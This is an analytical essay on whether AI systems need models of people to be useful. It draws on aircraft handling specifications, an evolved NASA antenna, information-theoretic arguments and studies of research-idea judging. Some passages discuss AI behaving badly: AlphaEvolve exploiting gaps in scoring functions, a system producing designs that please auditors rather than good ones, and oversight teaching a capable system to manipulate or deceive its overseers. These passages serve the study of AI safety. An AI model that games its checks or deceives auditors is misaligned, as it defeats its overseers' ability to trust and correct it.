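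The military specification of 1980 introduced limits on delay, and 0.1 seconds became the well-known maximum for the best grade of handling. Specifications can therefore be improved in response to failures, but only after the failures have happened. Limits also tend to stay in use after the reasons for them have been forgotten. Mitchell and colleagues note that the American helicopter specification of 1961 came with no report explaining the basis for its limits. Reviews in the early 1980s found that some helicopters met its requirements but were deficient, while others failed them but were acceptable. One set of criteria based on data from fighter-like aircraft proved impossible for large aircraft such as the B-1, B-2 and C-17 to meet without alteration. Someone who has only the numbers can't easily tell where they stop applying.

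To set new limits, engineers had to go back to pilots and needed a consistent way to record their opinions. *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969) provided a scale from 1 to 10, on which pilots rate an aircraft by answering up to three questions. An uncontrollable aircraft gets a 10. One that is controllable but unacceptable for its intended use gets 7 to 9, one that is acceptable but unsatisfactory gets 4 to 6, and a satisfactory one gets 1 to 3.

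Cooper and Harper also explain why engineers couldn't judge an aircraft only by how accurately people flew it. Pilots adapt, so they can hold a course equally well in a good aircraft and a poor one, but the poor one leaves them less attention for navigating, talking on the radio or planning what to do next. Measuring accuracy therefore misses the difference that matters, and at the time nobody could measure mental effort well enough to account for it.

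Some later criteria include a model of the pilot. In the Neal–Smith criteria of the 1970s, an engineer connects a mathematical pilot to a mathematical aircraft, requires the pair to track a target to a set standard, and works out how hard the pilot has to compensate. This supports the third premise, because the specification captured more of the relation by representing what the user does. The mathematical pilot is a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, but a very narrow one. It consists of a few equations for how someone moves a stick in response to an error, and would be of little use to a system for deceiving the pilot about anything else.

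Mitchell and colleagues still hold that pilots must give the final verdict on a new aircraft. The V-22 takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Its contract applied one specification when the rotors pointed forward and another the rest of the time. Neither fitted the aircraft well, so the contract also allowed it to qualify based on pilots' ratings.

### An antenna and two orbits

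Radio engineers can leave the user out more completely, since a radio signal has no opinions. A computer search designed one of the antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006 to study the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic field. Linden, Hornby and colleagues began with requirements that included the following:

- The signal had to be at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up. Zero means as strong as the signal from an antenna that radiates equally in all directions.
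- The antenna could reflect only a little of the power that reached it, which works out at less than 1% at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency.
- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 centimetres high and wide.

Their program described each antenna as a series of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how the antenna would perform, and the program multiplied three penalties together to get a score. It then kept the better antennas, varied them and repeated this. The winning shape had four identical arms of crookedly bent wire. The program had no representation of the scientists who wanted the data.

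*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how the mission moved to a much lower orbit during testing, after engineers had built the best antenna from each of two search programs. The satellites now also needed a signal within 40 degrees of straight up, though −5 decibels, about a third of the strength, would be enough there. The four arms sent no signal straight up because they were arranged symmetrically. The antenna was unchanged and still met the old requirements, but it was no longer useful.

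The engineers changed the search by hand. They replaced the four arms with one and ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely. They replaced one of the three penalties with a penalty for uneven signals around the antenna, because the satellites spun about 40 times a minute. They also rewrote the penalty for weak signals, so that in most directions the target was now 2 decibels and a signal of 1 decibel added one point. Below 0 decibels the penalty grew three times as fast, so a signal of −1 decibel added 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 points. Finally, they weighted the directions, so that at the lower frequency a shortfall between 40 and 80 degrees counted ten times as much as one closer to straight up.

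With these changes, the search produced a new antenna in less than a month. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas achieved 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for two conventional antennas that a contractor had designed. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one took about five.

Most of what the engineers did by hand required no information about people. Anyone who knows the orbit, the position of the ground station and the spin of the satellite can calculate which directions need a signal and why the signal should be even. The rule against branches came from what a workshop could make. A domain-restricted system with these facts could probably have rewritten the detailed requirements itself if someone had asked it for an antenna that would return data from the new orbit. People would still have had to supply that more general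 requirement, because the system could not have worked out that anybody wanted measurements of the magnetic field.

### Twenty bits

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general doubt in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. Shah treats everything an AI system might do as a very large set of possibilities and asks how much information it takes to select the one people want. Each bit halves the set, so picking one design from *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ *N* bits. For example, 20 bits are enough to pick one from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If any of *K* designs would satisfy people, it takes log₂(*N*/*K*) bits.

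Suppose a system can build about a million different latches, and a building owner supplies four requirements. The shares in the table are invented.

| Requirement | Share of the remaining designs that pass | Bits | Designs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the door shut in a strong wind | 1 in 64 | 6 | 16,384 |
| Opens under five pounds of force | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Works a hundred thousand times | 1 in 8 | 3 | 128 |
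| Costs less than 20 dollars | 1 in 4 | 2 | 32 |

The owner has supplied 15 bits of information. If any of the 32 remaining latches would do, the specification is complete. But if 24 of them catch sleeves, need a secret rhythm to open, or are unsuitable for some other unwritten reason, a system that picks at random has a one in four chance of choosing a suitable latch, and it needs two more bits to be sure of doing so.

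Shah argues that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. A system can go wrong by mistaking a little information for a complete instruction. Shah's example is a rule that an AI should avoid having large effects on the world. The rule provides a few bits as one consideration among many, but a system that treated it as its whole goal might never do anything. Shah thinks a system that had plenty of information and interpreted it correctly would understand people very well, and so be able to model them. Keeping a system from modeling people therefore means giving it fewer bits, which limits its usefulness. Shah thinks this applies even to tools that work from formal specifications.

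The argument is strongest for a general assistant. Shah contrasts Siri with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. A user might ask a general assistant for a thousand different things in a month, and nobody could write a specification for each. An assistant that can work out the missing requirements from its knowledge of people will be far more useful than one that can't.

The case for needing a model of the user is weaker for a single task, because a designer can have many bits of information about what people want without understanding them. A slip of paper with the serial number of the owner's favourite latch supplies all 20 bits, and a machine can build that latch without a model of the owner. The slip wouldn't help anyone choose a window for the owner, but a model of the owner would. How much a model of the user matters therefore depends on how often someone has to write a new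 specification. The engineers rewrote the antenna's requirements in a few weeks, and Gilruth's requirements covered every ordinary kind of aircraft.

Shah also points out that limiting usefulness is a strategic problem, because other developers may build the more useful systems anyway. On this view, avoiding human models makes sense only if developers can accept some loss of performance, for instance because governments have agreed to restrict everyone. This is a serious objection to relying on domain-restricted systems. But it implies only that such systems would be less useful, so it doesn't support the claim that they can't pursue useful things at all.

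### What a requirement reveals about its authors

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that a specification containing information about what people want gives some of that information to the system that receives it. They say that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about the motives behind them. A plan for a city's mass transit has to mention passengers. Even a set of abstract puzzles contains clues about whoever designed them, especially if the designers adapted the puzzles from human problems. They also cite work by Shah and others on what a system can learn about people's preferences from the state of the world. In one example from that work, a vase that is still unbroken in a room people use is evidence that they take care not to knock it over.

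The requirements for aircraft also reveal information about their users. Gilruth limited the pull needed for landing to 50 pounds with a wheel and 35 pounds with a stick. He set these limits at 80% of what a pilot can manage with one hand, so an engineer who knows the rule can work back to about 62 and 44 pounds. A system without the rule could still guess that whatever pulls the stick can't pull much harder than the limit. If it had previously assigned equal probability to 16 ranges of strength, and the requirement left only one, it would have gained four bits of information about pilots' strength.

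The antenna specification reveals less, but its limit of 15.24 centimetres is exactly six inches, which suggests that whoever wrote it was used to working in inches.

Whether such clues amount to a human model depends on what the system does with them. The program that evolved the antenna used 15.24 centimetres only to reject antennas that were too big, and it could not infer anything else from the figure. A very capable system might recognise it as six inches, and from thousands of specifications it could infer that its users are about five or six feet tall, burn easily and sleep at night. It would then have what deserves to be called a human model, although nobody had given it one. A more powerful system can therefore learn about people from a specification that is safe to give to a simple search program.

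Some leaks are also more dangerous than others. Knowing the strength of a pilot's arm would hardly help a system deceive the pilot. A record of how people revised a specification would help much more, because every correction shows something that its authors had overlooked. A system that saw the first rules for door levers and then the later rule about sleeves would learn what kind of fault gets past an inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation concerns this kind of knowledge. Developers could reduce the risk by giving the system only the current version of the specification.

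Kumar and Garrabrant don't quite settle how much leakage to accept. They describe the danger as the amount of information a system's knowledge shares with human preferences, which suggests that less is better but a little may be tolerable. However, they also say that if modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. Nobody could follow this second rule perfectly and still ask the system for anything in particular, so the first seems the better guide.

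### Loopholes

A specification can also fail because a system meets it in a way its authors didn't expect. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the ones that score best. The researchers found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting flaws in the scoring functions. For example, if a function had to be positive everywhere but the scorer checked it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find one that was positive at those points and negative between them.

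A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

*f*(*x*) = (*x* − 0.2)(*x* − 0.3)

passes all eleven tests. It is exactly zero at 0.2 and 0.3 and positive at the other nine points. But at 0.25 it is 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025, so it breaks the rule. A random function would rarely dip in just the right place. A search that tries many thousands of functions and keeps the highest scores will find the gap if breaking the rule there improves the score.

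This loophole is easy to close, because the scorer can calculate the function's lowest value instead of estimating it from samples. That takes more mathematics but no knowledge of what mathematicians like. The problem already defined exactly what counts as a solution, and the scorer was only a poor test of it. The early limits on handling, by contrast, failed because the requirement itself left out something that pilots needed. An aircraft with slow computers would still pass, however precisely engineers measured stick force per g. Fixing the requirement took flights, accidents and pilots' complaints.

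The antenna's designers faced both risks. A search can exploit errors in a simulator, just as AlphaEvolve exploited the gaps between test points. The designers therefore built the winning antenna and measured it in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. They could not have learned from those measurements that the orbit was about to change.

### Solved problems and verified programs

Mathematics provides the clearest examples of specifications without loopholes. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice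 takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 variables and twice as many for 21. The hypothesis held that cleverer methods might slow this growth but could not make it less than exponential, and the new method contradicts it because its running time grows less than exponentially.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a Lean-checked proof. Readers therefore only have to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, without trusting the system or sharing its reasoning. Anthropic announced its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

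Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had formulated the hypothesis by 2001, and researchers had since used it to argue that many other problems are hard. The refutation matters because of those arguments, which people had published before either system began work. The proof also met a standard that didn't include elegance. Within days, according to Fortnow, researchers had posted simpler proofs, which people will probably prefer to read, although Lean accepts the original too.

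A precise software specification can leave out a lot. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after first having to repair bugs. This is a large advance, since experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. The proofs concern particular security properties. For example, one shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error, whatever input they receive up to a set size.

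Having no memory errors is valuable to almost anyone who runs the programs, and the definition of this property doesn't refer to them. But a good library needs much more. A library whose functions all did nothing and returned zero would have no memory errors. To rule this out, the specification would have to state what each function should return. It would still leave out whether the functions are fast enough, whether their names make sense to programmers, and whether anyone needed the library. The specification could include speed as another number, but whether the names make sense depends on who reads them.

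None of this shows what a domain-restricted system could do. The models that refuted the hypothesis and verified the libraries learned from human text, including mathematicians' accounts of which approaches are promising and programmers' comments on what their code is for. They may have relied on that knowledge even where the specification didn't mention people. The antenna search is better evidence because it used only a simulator and a score. However, it searched only among bent wires, and engineers who knew a great deal about antennas had already decided what kinds of wire it could bend.

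## What can people contribute by selecting problems and results?

How much people can achieve by selecting problems and results, and how much of their time it takes, depends heavily on when they do it. The objection concludes that people must judge usefulness for a domain-restricted system. This could mean setting a target and limits before the system starts searching, or sorting through everything it produces. The engineers who used a search to evolve an antenna set its target and limits, and never had to look through thousands of candidate designs.

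### Before and after

A building owner who asks for a latch that works at twenty below zero influences every latch the system considers, because the choice comes before the search. An owner who picks from fifty finished latches is limited to what the system made, but may notice that a lever would catch on a sleeve without having thought of sleeves in advance. Choosing a problem well requires people to foresee what will matter, while those who inspect a finished product only have to recognise it, so they can catch faults that the specification didn't rule out.

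Scientists who use AI already combine choosing a problem before research starts with selecting among a system's outputs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. Scientists developing a specific research question usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Those still exploring directions often asked the model what to investigate. A scientist who picks a problem from the model's list is doing both. ChatGPT can draw on a great deal of human writing about which problems are interesting. A domain-restricted system could not, so a scientist choosing from its list would probably have to reject more dull problems.

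### Ten bits from a thousand designs

Picking one of *N* outputs supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, because there are only *N* possible choices. For 1,000 candidates, that is about 10 bits, or less if most of them are obviously hopeless, since anyone could then have predicted much of the choice. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates to inspect, so an owner would have to inspect about a million latches to supply the 20 bits that a serial number on a slip of paper can hold.

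Choosing one result from 1,000 supplies about ten bits, which can still be enough to get a useful one. If one in a thousand of the latches a system makes would suit the owner, a batch of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of including a suitable latch, and the owner only has to spot it. If only one in a million would suit, the chance falls to 0.1%. A thousand random heaps of brass and springs would almost certainly contain no latch at all. Selecting from finished results therefore works best when the system has already discarded most of the failures by other means, such as calculating which latches would blow open in a wind. Shah's point that useful systems need many bits about what people want is a bigger problem for people who only sort outputs than for people who can write requirements.

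People can supply the same information with less effort if they choose in rounds. An owner might choose a lever over a knob, then steel over brass. Ten such choices supply up to ten bits, and the owner considers 20 options instead of 1,000. The options have to differ in ways that matter to the owner. The system also has to present each choice before it works out the details, so this method comes close to writing a specification one line at a time.

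### Auditing a transit system

Kumar and Garrabrant want people to examine outputs for another reason, to find out whether the system can be trusted. They imagine developers who have built a powerful AI system and want it to design the mass transit for a new city. The developers aren't certain the system is safe, so they first run it on data about an imaginary city, and then on stranger data. Each time the design looks reasonable, and the system backs it up with arguments and measurements. The developers then have to decide whether to build what it proposes for the real city.

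Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a design produced by an AI system more if the system had no human model. A system that knows what people approve of may have found a good design, or just one that wins approval. The developers can't easily tell which, because they assess the design with the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, where a high mark is better evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the subject than if the student studied only past papers.

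Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of a system's designs are good, that 90% of the good ones look good to the auditors, and that 5% of the bad ones do too. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | looks good) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3.

Suppose a second system produces as many good designs as the first but can predict what pleases people, so half of its bad designs look good.

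| Out of 1,000 designs | No human model | Knows what pleases people |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that look good | 90 | 90 |
| Bad designs that look good | 45 | 450 |
| Chance that a good-looking design is good | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The auditors are just as careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence of a good design in the second. Before the audit, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 9. Approval multiplies those odds by 18 for the first system and by only 1.8 for the second.

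The comparison is a little unfair to the second system, because a planner who understands passengers should produce more good designs. But its share of good designs would have to rise a lot, to about 53%, before the auditors' approval was as reassuring as it is for the first system.

A second team of auditors helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two teams' errors are independent, a design from the first system that satisfies both has about a 97% chance of being good. But a system that exploits a weakness all the auditors share, such as trusting a report with detailed graphs, could fool ten teams as easily as one. Developers would do better to add a different kind of check, such as simulating a year of the proposed timetable. The report's presentation doesn't affect a simulation's result, although a simulation can only test for problems that its programmers thought to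 include.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models doesn't solve the whole problem. When auditors find a flawed design, the developers will probably reject it, try to repair the system and run it again. In a single run of the first system, the auditors approve a bad design only 4.5% of the time, but if the developers keep running it until a design passes, they end up with a bad one a third of the time. Repairs can make this worse because developers fix only the faults they notice, so over many rounds the process favours systems whose faults are hard to see.

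They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, and the log₂ *N* limit is one reason to agree. Developers who go through 16 versions and keep one apply at most four bits of selection for a good appearance. A system that compares a million designs against its own model of the auditors can apply about 20 bits each time it runs.

### How well people judge

The auditors in this example recognise most good designs and reject nearly all bad ones. People judge research ideas much less accurately, at least before anyone has tried them. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 24. Each researcher received a random idea from topics they had chosen and wrote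 a short paper on the results. Reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as proposals.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
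| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas were clearly ahead on paper but slightly behind once people had tried them. The final difference between the two groups could be chance because there were only 43 projects, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that were more exciting on paper tended to be less exciting in practice.

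The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who read the proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it had worked, and they noticed faults that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely missed, such as heavy computing requirements and a failure to compare the method with existing ones. Some AI proposals had included expensive studies with human judges. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects, but leaving out those six doesn't change the result.

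The model's ideas looked better than they were, as we would expect from the audit argument if a system is trained on human writing. But the experiment doesn't show that the ideas looked good because they suited reviewers' tastes. The model may have had too little information about which experiments succeed, and newer models may have more.

Even experienced researchers often disagree about proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When they worked alone, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After each researcher discussed the proposals with a partner and revised the scores, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%, but only for judgements in which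 the researcher felt strongly confident.

The discussions showed why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would remove many of these disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and experiments could eventually settle those. In another 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments can't show which weights are right, so the choice of judge matters most in these cases.

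Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. They estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of the AI models they tried, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. The human figure is high partly because Baig and colleagues left out the difficult pairs. It also measures only agreement between researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

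Unreliable judgement greatly reduces the information in a choice. If either of two proposals is equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks it with probability *p*, the choice supplies

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. A perfect judge supplies one bit. If another researcher's preference counts as the right answer, a judge who matches it 77% of the time supplies 0.22 bits, one who matches it 60% of the time supplies 0.03, and one at 53% supplies less than 0.003. The ten bits from a thousand candidates are therefore an upper limit that groups of experts may not come near. An owner who picks a latch for their own front door is in a better position, because nobody else has to agree about how it looks. But the owner can still be wrong about how long it will last.

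### More candidates than anyone can test

Judging also takes time. In the *TASTE* experiment, researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. They saw only three of the 80 proposals the system had drafted for each research question. At six minutes each, one person would have needed 360 hours to score all 80 for all 45 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the filtering, although it later scored close to chance on the test. It may have been better at removing the worst drafts than at comparing the rest, but nobody knows how many good proposals it rejected.

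Trying an idea takes far longer than reading about it. The researchers in Si and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 103 hours on each project, whereas reviewing a finished one took 52.5 minutes, so one project took about as long as 118 reviews. The reviews were worth reading because of the evidence the projects produced.

Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Hall notes that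 the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

A longer queue of hypotheses isn't necessarily worse. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. He hopes AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and value, but these are hard to combine. Suppose a lab has time for one of two experiments. The first has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 unit, and the second has a 5% chance of a result worth 30. The second is better on average, at 1.5 units compared with 0.8. If its result is worth only 10 units, its average falls to 0.5 and the first is better. A system that knows enough chemistry might estimate the probabilities, but somebody has to say what the results are worth.

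The survey also suggests that human judgement isn't always the scarce resource. Codreanu told Hall that formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, whereas scientists have to test a predicted protein function in a living system. People can let a system attempt a thousand problems and look only at those it solves if a proof assistant does the checking, but they have to choose carefully before they start if each test takes a month in a laboratory. In both cases, choosing problems is probably a better use of their time than reading unsorted outputs. However, scientists could be choosing too cautiously, since about half of those surveyed said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

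### Learning from what people pick

A system can also come to model the people who select from its output. If an owner takes one latch from a batch and the system isn't trained on that choice, it learns nothing about the owner, but its next batch will be no better. Developers therefore have a reason to train it on the choice, so that it stops making latches nobody wants. After 10,000 choices among 1,000 candidates each, the training data could hold up to about 100,000 bits of information about what people pick. That could support a much more detailed model of people than the 15 weights Gangloff fitted to mathematicians' choices.

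The *TASTE* experiment is a small example of what models can learn from such data. Baig and colleagues showed the models some of the researchers' scores and preferences and asked them to predict others. The examples improved the predictions of some models but not all, so they did contain usable information. In their explanations, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These rules describe the researcher more than they describe what makes a proposal good. The models had also already learned about people from human text, so a system without that background might learn less from the same examples.

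A system learns about people when its training signal depends on them. If a rig opens and closes a latch until it breaks, a system trained on the number of cycles is learning about latches, while one trained on an owner's choices is learning partly about the owner. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing safety methods might work without human models if an independent algorithm supplied the feedback instead of a person. This is easy for the latch but much harder for the transit system, because the results that matter may take decades to appear, and developers will want people to judge the design and the reasoning behind it long before then.

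### Does oversight teach a system about its overseers?

Garrabrant and Shah discussed this question at length in 2021. They considered very capable systems for subjects such as physics, and training methods in which people judge a system's reasoning as well as whether its answers are right. In one such method, iterated amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI assistants, and developers train a new system to reproduce the results.

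Shah's main claim was that how much a system knows about people depends mostly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. A system for physics needs to know little about people even if people train it, whereas a system for marketing needs to know a lot. Garrabrant answered that oversight gives a system information about people even when the task doesn't, because the system learns from how its overseers judge. Shah came to accept much of this, agreeing that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people but that feedback on reasoning carries much more information about them. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up, but would add only about 1% to a marketing system's.

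Suppose, for illustration, that without oversight a physics system would have 100 bits of information about people and a marketing system would have 100,000. Shah's guesses then imply that oversight adds 900 bits to the first and 1,000 to the second. The overseers reveal about the same amount about themselves in each case, but that information is most of what the physics system has about people.

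Garrabrant's stronger reason for concern was that modelling people makes a system harder to inspect. If a system isn't supposed to think about people, an inspector only has to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, which Garrabrant thought researchers might manage after many years of work. If the training method requires the system to model its overseers, the inspector has to tell honest thoughts about them from manipulative ones, and Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that. If he is right, even a small amount of modelling could matter, because inspectors could no longer enforce the simplest rule, that the system must not think about people.

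Shah was more optimistic about oversight and saw dangers in doing without it. A system that receives feedback only on its results has to find its own way of reasoning, which may be very strange and hard for people to understand. Garrabrant agreed this was a serious risk. He wasn't sure which of the two risks was greater, and argued that researchers should study both, since almost all attention was going to methods that involve human models. Shah still thought oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work as an overall plan.

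Shah also distinguished between systems a little more capable than people and systems far more capable. He mostly accepted that the first kind wouldn't deceive anyone if they were ignorant of people. But he thought a far more capable system might want more resources, start learning about the people who controlled those resources, and quickly learn enough to deceive them. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever.

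Neither of them had measured how much a system learns from oversight, so the size of the effect is a guess. Shah's concession is still useful for simpler tasks. When a test can show whether a design works, developers can train on the test results and keep people's opinions of the reasoning out of the system. They may need those opinions for the transit system, because a year of simulated trains won't reveal every fault.

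The developers could at least reserve one group of auditors for the end and never train on its verdicts. If the design fails, a detailed explanation would help the developers repair the system, but it would also show them, and perhaps the system, what those auditors look for. If the auditors answer only yes or no, each audit reveals at most one bit of information on average, but the developers have to find the fault themselves.
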